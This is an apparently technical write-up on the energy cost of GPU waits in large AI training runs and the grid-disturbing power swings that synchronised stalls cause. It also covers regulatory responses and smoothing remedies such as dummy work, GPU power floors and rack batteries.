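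Power during data exchanges varies much more. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 50,000-GPU job that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating, or 700 and 140 watts per GPU. Kim and colleagues measured a smaller drop on NVIDIA's newer B300. The H100's idle power in this table is the value that *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses in its calculations.

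| Phase | H100 (700-watt limit) | B300 (1,100-watt limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Over 600 W | 940–1,040 W |
| Exchanging data | 140 W in Jensen's example | About 640 W |
| Short of training data | – | About 575 W |
| Saving a checkpoint | Just over 100 W | 190–195 W |
| Hanging | – | 190–195 W |
| Idle, with no program | About 100 W | About 135 W |

*Kareus* (Wu, Chung and Chowdhury, 2026) divides a GPU's power into dynamic and static power. Dynamic power comes from computing and memory activity, and rises with the clock speed and the square of the voltage. Every part of the chip draws static power as long as the chip is on. A GPU polling for data in a collective does almost no arithmetic, but it still draws static power and runs the communication kernel.

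A waiting GPU's clock speed often stays high so that it can resume work quickly. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) found in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* that an L40S, a smaller NVIDIA GPU, drew about 110 watts while its program was loaded but inactive, and 35 watts after the program ended. In a separate test, power remained high even after 34 minutes of inactivity.

Power readings can also help locate a wait. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) shows the power drawn by eight nodes while they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Power dropped on all the nodes together when they synchronised. A drop on a single node during computation probably meant that it was waiting for results from another node.

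### Energy per trained token

Waiting matters for energy because it reduces useful work more than it reduces power:

energy per token = average power per GPU ÷ tokens per second per GPU

Fernandez and colleagues measured throughput and power as a training job grew from 128 to 2,048 H100s. Throughput per GPU fell by 37%, but power per GPU fell by 6%. On the larger cluster, tensor parallelism recovered most of the lost throughput and raised power by only 30 watts per GPU.

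| | 128 GPUs | 2,048 GPUs | 2,048 GPUs with tensor parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per GPU | 658 W | 620 W | About 650 W |
| Throughput per GPU | 100% | 63% | 96% |
| Energy per token | 100% | 150% | 103% |

The first two columns also give a rough estimate of the power each GPU drew during the added waits. On 2,048 GPUs, each step took 1.59 times as long and used 1.50 times as much energy. If the computation itself used the same energy as before, each GPU drew 0.50/0.59 of its normal 658 watts in the extra time, or about 555 watts.

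This is four times the 140 watts in Jensen and colleagues' example. The difference probably comes from what the GPUs do while they wait. In the scaling test, they were gathering weights and summing gradients almost constantly, which keeps the memory and the communication kernels active. GPUs that have finished their own transfers and are only waiting for others do much less. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) also reports that power can fall close to the idle level during communication. The two values therefore serve best as a low and a high estimate.

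Waiting for training data has a similar effect. In one run at Samsung SDS, slow data preparation cut throughput from 52,000 to 21,000 tokens per second, while power per GPU fell from roughly 990 watts to 575, so energy per token rose by about 44%.

### Waits, discarded steps and spares

Suppose that 100,000 H100s train for one day, with these losses:

- The GPUs wait for 13% of the time. Lei and colleagues measured this share for training jobs on a university cluster.
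- Of the steps they compute, 4.5% are replays or rollbacks, as in Google's Gemini 2.5 run.
- Another 12,500 GPUs are idle spares. This is one for every eight active GPUs, the same ratio as at Meta's Prometheus cluster.

| Use | GPU-hours | Power per GPU | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that count | 1,994,000 | 658 W | 1,312 MWh |
| Discarded or repeated steps | 94,000 | 658 W | 62 MWh |
| Waits, low estimate | 312,000 | 140 W | 44 MWh |
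| Waits, high estimate | 312,000 | 555 W | 173 MWh |
| Spares | 300,000 | 100 W | 30 MWh |

The three losses take up 26% of all GPU-hours but only 9% of the energy with the low estimate for waits, or 17% with the high one. Discarded steps use less than a third as many GPU-hours as waits, but more energy with the low estimate.

The 13% is the least certain input. Lei and colleagues counted only pauses of at least five seconds with almost no activity, which leaves out most of the short waits inside a training step. But their cluster had only 24 H100s among 756 GPUs and ran many research jobs that were probably less well tuned than a frontier run. The pauses used 6% of the training jobs' energy, so the GPUs drew about 43% as much power during them as when active, which is between the two estimates in the table.

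Repeating lost work would have used energy much faster than waiting did during the three-hour hang at Samsung SDS. The 16 GPUs used about 9 kilowatt-hours in total during the hang. The job had last saved a checkpoint 350 steps earlier, and repeating those steps would have used almost 8 kilowatt-hours in only half an hour.

Companies discard far more work before the final run begins. Morrison and colleagues used 459 megawatt-hours on 813 development runs and 913 megawatt-hours on the final training of their models. The development total includes failed runs and deliberate experiments, so it can't be used to measure the energy lost to faults. Their figures cover only GPUs and are extrapolated from one node, but they are more realistic than Meta's estimates for its Llama models, because Meta assumed that every GPU drew full power throughout training.

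Spares may use more energy than the example assumes if they keep a program loaded to start faster. Lei and colleagues' energy figures imply that an inactive B200 with a program loaded draws about 218 watts. Lowering a spare's clock speed would save some of this power. The change can take up to about half a second, which is too long for many waits inside a step but hardly matters for a spare that may be unused for hours.

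Some operators keep power high during waits because rapid changes in power can harm the electricity grid. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, keeping GPUs at 90% or more of their rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Meta's software runs dummy calculations that can draw nearly 800 watts on each GB200. With such methods, a GPU uses almost as much energy waiting as it does computing.

### Losses outside the GPU

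The rest of the rack also uses power during a wait. Meta budgeted 49.2 kilowatts for a rack of 36 GB200s, including 34.6 for the GPUs. That leaves about 400 watts per GPU for processors, network equipment, fans and other parts. If each GPU's power fell by 80%, from 960 to 192 watts, and the other parts drew the same as before, the rack's power would fall by only 56%.

Changing loads also make power conversion less efficient. In *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency*, Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues (2026) calculated that when a load switches between 5 kilowatts and 510 watts once per second, 89.45% of the energy from the rack's supply reaches the chip, compared with 90.96% for a steady load with the same average. The changing load therefore needs 1.7% more electricity to deliver the same energy to the chip. This slightly increases the energy used while GPUs wait,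 as well as the energy used for computing.

### Slowing down GPUs that would have to wait

A GPU that finishes early and then waits has used more energy than necessary. *Kareus* explains that dynamic power grows roughly with the cube of the clock speed, so doing the same work more slowly takes less dynamic energy. If a healthy replica computes for five seconds and then waits one second for a straggler, running it at five sixths of its speed would use about 31% less dynamic energy without lengthening the step.

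*Reducing Energy Bloat in Large Model Training* (2023) presents Perseus, a system that plans such slowdowns. It needs advance notice of a straggler, so it suits lasting causes such as a power limit better than random delays. Perseus also slows parts of a pipeline that would otherwise finish too early. In a test that trained a small model on 16 A100s, this cut energy per step by 7%, from 26.7 to 24.9 kilojoules, while the step time stayed at 5.6 seconds.

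By contrast, overlapping more communication with computation in the same test shortened the step by 5% but saved less than 1% of the energy. The GPUs still had to do the same work, and static power accounted for only a fifth of their energy use. Removing a wait therefore mainly saves time, while slowing a GPU that would have to wait anyway saves energy.

### Why Meta runs more GPUs at lower power

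A data centre with a fixed power supply can run fewer GPUs at full power or more of them at a lower limit. Ardestani and colleagues faced this choice when they planned Meta's 150-megawatt site for GB200s, which can draw up to 1,200 watts each. They wanted the highest throughput for the whole cluster:

cluster throughput = number of GPUs × speed per GPU

number of GPUs ≈ available power ÷ (power limit per GPU + other power per GPU)

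A lower limit doesn't slow every part of training equally. Communication hardly depends on it, because the network sets the pace. Memory bandwidth stays constant between 1,200 and 1,000 watts, but is 15% lower at 800. Large matrix multiplications slow down the most, since they need the tensor cores at full speed. Meta simulated the combined effect:

| Limit per GPU | Speed per GPU | Number of GPUs (implied) | Cluster throughput |
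|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 115% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 120% | 106% |

Cutting each GPU's power by a sixth, from 1,200 to 1,000 watts, slows it by only a twentieth. Below 1,000 watts, speed falls faster, and every extra GPU also needs its share of network equipment and cooling. Meta settled on 960 watts, or 80% of the maximum. It estimated that the site could then hold 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000 and deliver about 11% more throughput. It installed about 83,000, partly because of the number of ports on its network switches.

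Measurements after installation showed that the racks had spare power, so Meta raised the limit to 1,020 watts, which made training 2 to 3% faster. A job that uses a fixed number of GPUs still runs more slowly than it would at 1,200 watts, so the limit benefits only the site as a whole.

Waits make lower power limits look slightly better for each GPU, because the limits slow only part of the step. If a step has five seconds of computation and one second of exposed communication, a limit that lengthens the computation by 6% makes the step 6.3 seconds long, an increase of only 5%. Slower computation also gives the GPUs more time to overlap transfers with it. But waits then use a larger share of the energy, because computing takes less power while static power stays about the same.

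While GPUs wait, part of a limited power supply also goes unused. Other jobs can't easily use it because the GPUs need it back within seconds. For Meta, this lost capacity matters more than the electricity bill, since GPUs and buildings cost far more than the power they use.

The extra GPUs add waits and failures. With the same total batch, each GPU has less computation to overlap with its communication. Meta's estimate assumes that the software overlaps the two well and handles failures well enough for throughput to keep growing with the number of GPUs.

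This assumption matters a great deal at the failure rate reported for Prometheus, one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on all 74,000 GPUs would stop every 38 minutes, and one on 86,000 every 33 minutes. If a job loses four minutes at each stop, the 11% gain shrinks to about 9%, and if it loses ten minutes, to about 5%. The gain would be larger if GPUs failed less often at lower power, but Meta gives no failure rates for different power limits.

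## Power swings when all the GPUs stop at once

GPUs draw less power when waiting than when computing, and in a synchronous job they all wait at the same time. The power draw of a whole data centre can therefore fall and recover within seconds. These swings can disturb the electricity grid, whatever the job's average energy use.

### Why the dips do not average out

An ordinary data centre runs millions of small jobs that start and stop at different times. When one job pauses, another becomes busy, so the total load changes slowly. In lockstep training, the GPUs' dips in power draw happen at the same time and add up.

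Suppose that a GPU draws 700 watts for 80% of the time and 140 watts for the rest. Its average is 588 watts, and its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is 224 watts. For *N* GPUs, the standard deviation of the total is

independent GPUs: √*N* × 224 watts

synchronised GPUs: *N* × 224 watts

With 100,000 GPUs, the average load is 58.8 megawatts whether the GPUs run independently or in sync. The load varies by about 71 kilowatts, or 0.1%, when they run independently, and by 22.4 megawatts, or 38%, when they are synchronised.

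According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), the data centre industry first noticed these swings in 2023, when the first very large training clusters started up. Inference, the use of trained models to answer requests, does not produce similar swings.

### Steps, checkpoints and failures

Power falls at several points in a training run. This table gives the estimated drop at each for 100,000 H100s, using the GPU power readings from the energy comparison above.

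| Event | How often | Power per GPU during the event | Drop in GPU power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exchange within a step | Every 6 to 20 seconds | 140–555 W | 10–56 MW |
| Checkpoint that stops all GPUs | Every few minutes or more | Just over 100 W | 50–60 MW |
| Failure and restart | Every 18 to 50 minutes | About 100 W once the program has ended | 50–60 MW |

For the largest swing within a step, the calculation is

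100,000 × (700 − 140) watts = 56 megawatts

The low estimate of 10 megawatts applies if the GPUs keep moving data while they wait. Overlapping communication with computation also makes the dip smaller, because fewer GPUs run out of work. Asynchronous checkpointing makes the checkpoint dips much shorter.

A failure causes a longer drop. The healthy GPUs finish their current work, wait for the missing one and may stay at low power for minutes. When the job restarts, all the GPUs start computing at once, so the load jumps back up.

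*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports power swings on the order of tens of megawatts. If each of the run's 16,384 GPUs fell from 700 to 140 watts, their total power would drop by only about 9 megawatts, so the reported figure probably describes a larger group of GPUs or includes other equipment.

The length of a step sets the basic frequency of the swing. A six-second step gives 0.17 hertz (cycles per second), and a 20-second step gives 0.05 hertz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 0.05 to 1 hertz for swings of tens of megawatts.

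Sharp dips also contain higher frequencies. In a measured trace from a large job on H100 racks, Choukse and colleagues found that most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz. Jensen and colleagues analysed a version of the same trace and found that its deepest dips came about 22 seconds apart, or at 0.045 hertz. Both results can be right, because any sharp, repeating wave is the sum of smooth waves at multiples of its basic frequency. For a load that switches between two levels, the height of each smooth wave above its average is

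2Δ*P* ÷ (*hπ*) × |sin(*hπD*)|

where Δ*P* is the full size of the swing, *h* is the multiple and *D* is the share of time at high power. A 56-megawatt swing with equal times at high and low power has a wave of 36 megawatts at the basic frequency, 12 at three times that frequency and 7 at five times.

### How a swing builds up in the grid

Generators have to match the load at every moment. They speed up if the load suddenly falls, because they briefly supply too much power, and slow down if it rises. Their controls correct this, but large machines respond slowly. Jensen and colleagues report that a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts per minute, so one such turbine would need about three to six minutes to follow a 56-megawatt change. According to NVIDIA, generation can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

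Repeated power swings can cause more trouble than a single one. Generators at opposite ends of a long transmission line speed up and slow down against each other at a natural frequency, somewhat like weights joined by a spring. If the load swings at that frequency, each swing adds to the motion left over from the last, and the oscillation grows until the grid's damping removes as much energy in each cycle as the load adds.

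Choukse and colleagues list several natural frequency ranges:

| Frequency | What oscillates |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Distant parts of a grid, against each other |
| 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in one plant or in neighbouring plants |
| 7 to over 100 Hz | Sections of a turbine shaft, which twist against each other |

Twisting can fatigue or break a shaft, but the step cycle is too slow to match that frequency range well. In the 56-megawatt example, a one-hertz swing would have a 7-hertz component of only about 5 megawatts, and a 20-second cycle would have one of about 0.25 megawatts. Faster changes during computation could matter more, since Krajacic and colleagues note that some training loads also fluctuate at 5 to 30 hertz while the GPUs are busy.

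The slow oscillations between regions are a closer match, and Krajacic and colleagues simulated them on three test grids. In one simulation, a data centre drew an average of 150 megawatts from a weak grid, and its load swung at the grid's natural frequency. The voltage stayed within bounds when the load swung 70 megawatts above and below the average, but the grid became unstable at 80 megawatts. Grids two or three times as strong withstood the 80-megawatt swings.

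The researchers then cut the damping of the main generator to a tenth. The grid could now withstand swings of 41.2 megawatts either side of the average, but not 41.3. The limit rose to about 75 megawatts when the frequency of the swings was 10% lower, and to 136 megawatts when it was 10% higher.

Avoiding one exact frequency is not enough, though. On another test grid, with a natural frequency of 0.62 hertz, the strongest response moved to 0.60 and then 0.57 hertz as the swings grew. A swing at 0.20 hertz, which corresponds to a training step of about five seconds, also caused large oscillations because its third harmonic, 0.60 hertz, fell on the resonance.

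Two data centres in the same area caused roughly twice the voltage oscillation of one when their power use rose and fell together. When one was half a cycle behind the other, the oscillation fell to about 3% of what a single data centre caused. Krajacic and colleagues suggest that scheduling jobs out of phase could protect the grid. The schedule would need constant adjustment, because a job with 20-second steps and one with 20.1-second steps drift from opposite phases into phase in about 33 minutes. The benefit also depends on where the data centres are, because the grid between them can delay one swing relative to the other.

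### What has happened on real grids

In January 2019, a power oscillation that began in Florida spread through the eastern United States at about 0.25 hertz. Choukse and colleagues attribute it to an unstable unit at a gas-fired power plant, with a driving force of about 200 megawatts, and report no serious disruption. Jensen and colleagues instead attribute it to an oscillating load and report damaged generators. The power plant is the more convincing source, since the oscillation ended when operators took the unit out of service.

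A large training job could cause a larger power swing than that unit did. If one job used an entire one-gigawatt site and its racks' power draw fell by 56%, as in the earlier rack example, the load would drop by about 560 megawatts. Whether the grid then oscillated would depend on the frequency of the swings, the grid's damping and the site's location.

There is little direct evidence about AI training. Choukse and colleagues write that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronised computing loads, but they cite a document from 2019, four years before the industry noticed the problem. Better evidence comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports "significant oscillations" and sudden load reductions by customers, both within seconds, but does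 not give their size or link them to training runs.

The largest recorded load losses began with disturbances on the grid, whereas the change in load during a training stall begins inside the data centre. PJM (2026), the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, reports that nearly 3.9 gigawatts of data centres switched to their own generators on July 22, 2026, after a routine disturbance on the transmission network. A similar event in Northern Virginia in July 2024 involved 1.5 gigawatts. The 2026 event was about 70 times as large as the 56-megawatt swing. It shows that sudden changes in load can affect voltage and frequency across a wide area, but not how often training causes such changes.

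### Limits and new rules

Utilities can limit a data centre's swings in two ways, which Choukse and colleagues describe with examples:

- Limits over time set how quickly power may rise or fall, and how far it may move at once without counting as a ramp.
- Limits by frequency set how much of the variation may fall in a sensitive range. One example allows at most 20% of it between 0.1 and 20 hertz.

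Utilities have different requirements because their grids have different weak points. If a utility limited sudden changes in load to 10 megawatts, a job that draws 100 megawatts could suddenly change its draw by only 10%.

In the United States, the first steps have been voluntary. NERC sent recommendations to utilities and grid operators in September 2025 and found from their replies that most lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. In May 2026, it issued a more urgent alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert lists seven actions for grid companies, including asking whether a site will train AI models, collecting its expected ramp rates and installing recorders that capture fast changes. The companies had to report on their progress but face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

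The alert requests ramp rates in megawatts per minute. This unit suits a restart, but it can hide power swings within a training step. A load that falls by 56 megawatts and recovers three times a minute may show no change from one minute to the next, so the fast recorders are important for finding oscillations.

In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) directed NERC to file mandatory reliability standards (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). Proposed standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They would cover computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). If each GB200 uses as much power as at Meta's 150-megawatt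 site, 50 megawatts supplies about 28,000 of them, so the rules would also cover clusters much smaller than the largest used for training.

NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's proposal would require large computing sites to stay connected during brief disturbances in voltage and frequency. It would apply from January 16, 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. The proposal addresses events like the one in July, but PJM still has to develop its requirements on ramp rates, which matter more for training stalls.

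### Filling the dips with extra work

The quickest remedy to install is software that keeps waiting GPUs busy. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, which checks each GPU's activity about once a millisecond. When activity drops below a threshold, Firefly starts matrix multiplications whose results aren't needed, and it stops them when the real work resumes.

Detecting when training has resumed is difficult because the GPU's counters do not separate one program's activity from another's, so Firefly has to pause its own work regularly to check. It slowed training by less than 5%, but a loss close to that limit on 100,000 GPUs would equal the output of almost 5,000 of them. The constant monitoring also occupies CPU cores, and a crash in the dummy program can bring down the training job.

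Oracle uses a similar method on its cloud clusters. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* explains that the company could install the method quickly on its existing machines.

NVIDIA's GB200 can do much of this in the GPU itself. Operators choose three settings:

1. The ramp rates limit how fast the GPU's power may rise or fall.
2. The power floor keeps the GPU above a minimum level during training, even when it has little to do.
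3. The stop delay sets how long the GPU stays at that floor after all work has ended.

The hardware reacts faster than Firefly and does not need changes to the training program. Its main drawback is that it uses more energy. With the floor at 90% of rated power, the 10.5% increase in the simulation described earlier would add about 7 megawatts to the load of 100,000 H100s that average 658 watts each. A long stop delay also uses a lot of energy, since keeping 100,000 GB200s at 90% of their 1,200 watts through a three-minute stall would take 5.4 megawatt-hours.

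Even at its highest setting, the GB200's power floor is only 90% of rated power, and brief peaks can reach at least 110%, so power can still vary by 20% of the rated level. The 100-megawatt job with a 10-megawatt limit would therefore need further measures to comply.

The feature also wears out. Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years. But Oracle puts the life of built-in smoothing on some newer NVIDIA racks at one to two years, depending on use. Wear depends on how often the feature operates and how much extra energy it uses, so published measurements from long training runs would help settle how long it lasts.

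Ramp limits waste time rather than energy if GPUs have to wait to draw full power. Suppose a restarting cluster needs 60 more megawatts and its utility allows an increase of 10 megawatts per minute. The cluster takes six minutes to reach full power. If training speed rises in step with power, the job loses the equivalent of three minutes at full speed. With a failure every 18 minutes, that would be a sixth of its time. Operators can avoid some of this loss by running dummy work during the recovery to keep power from falling far.

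### Storing energy in the rack

Batteries and capacitors can smooth power draw without wasting energy on dummy work. They charge while the GPUs wait and discharge while the GPUs compute, losing some energy in each conversion.

The kind of energy storage an operator needs depends on how long the dip lasts. NVIDIA's GB300 racks have capacitors that cover changes of up to about 60 milliseconds. A dip of several seconds requires much more storage, usually batteries.

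Jensen and colleagues built a prototype, EasyRider, that sits between the rack and the rest of the building's power system. Its capacitors and coils absorb power changes lasting up to about 50 milliseconds, and a battery handles slower ones. Sensors control the battery without waiting for a signal from the training software.

If the rack's power suddenly falls by Δ*P*, the battery starts charging at the same rate, so the grid sees no immediate change. The charging then fades:

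power from the grid after *t* seconds = new rack power + Δ*P* × *e*^(−*βt*)

energy the battery absorbs = Δ*P* ÷ *β*

A smaller *β* makes grid power change more gradually but requires a larger battery. If a 125-kilowatt rack loses 80% of its load, or 100 kilowatts, and *β* is 0.1 per second, the grid still supplies 37 of those 100 kilowatts after 10 seconds and 5 after 30 seconds. The battery absorbs 1 megajoule, or 0.28 kilowatt-hours, in total. When the rack's load rises again, the battery supplies the difference while grid power catches up. Slower-acting software keeps the battery partly charged, so that it can either absorb or supply power, and avoids deep discharges that would shorten its life.

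In a test with a power trace from a commercial rack, the prototype spread an almost instant 80% drop in power over tens of seconds. But it is rated for only 10 kilowatts, while modern AI racks draw more than 100.

Covering a restart takes much more energy storage than smoothing the power swings within a training step. Suppose 100,000 H100s compute for 18 seconds and then wait for 2, and their power falls by 56 megawatts during the wait. Keeping their draw from the grid constant takes about 28 kilowatt-hours of storage. Supplying a 60-megawatt restart while the grid ramps up at 10 megawatts per minute takes 3,000 kilowatt-hours, more than 100 times as much. Most of that capacity would be unused between failures.

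| Remedy | Best suited to | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy computation | Swings within a step, short stalls | Energy and up to 5% of training speed | Firefly tests on real GPUs |
| GPU power floor | Swings within a step, short stalls | Energy and hardware wear | Test load on GB200s, simulated training |
| GPU ramp limits | Starts and stops | Time or extra energy | Test load on GB200s |
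| Capacitors | Changes under 0.1 seconds | Equipment | Part of GB300 racks |
| Rack batteries | Dips of seconds | Equipment and space | EasyRider's 10-kilowatt prototype |

Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage with GPU controls. Storage would smooth the regular swings, and the GPUs would limit their own power at starts and stops or when the storage ran out. The storage calculation supports this division. Jensen and colleagues object to batteries that depend on software signals, because a rack's monitoring can take up to a second to detect a change. EasyRider's direct control avoids this delay when power changes suddenly, and the GPU settings could still limit power during a planned restart.

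A single large battery for the whole site would also protect the grid, but it would not protect the equipment between the battery and the racks, and one fault could expose the grid to the full swing. Choukse and colleagues favour batteries in the racks for similar reasons, but suggest adding site batteries for larger clusters. As a last resort, they propose a monitor that detects dangerous frequencies and slows the GPUs. If that fails, it would disconnect part of the load, which would protect the grid but stop the run.

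### A smoother that lengthened a stall

Power protection can also slow a recovery. In Meta's failure test on about 98,000 H100s, all the GPUs stopped at once and triggered the power smoother, which accounted for 45 seconds of the three-minute stall that Salpekar and colleagues measured. Those 45 seconds wasted about 1,200 GPU-hours. With a failure every 18 minutes and a second stall when the replica returns, avoiding the delay would raise effective training time from 71.6% to 75.4%.

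Continuing to train on the healthy replicas after a failure should make the drop in power demand on the grid smaller. If each waiting GPU's power fell by 560 watts, a stall of the whole job would cut demand by 55 megawatts, while the loss of one replica would cut it by less than 5. Detecting the failure sooner would shorten the larger drop, so energy storage would have less to offset.
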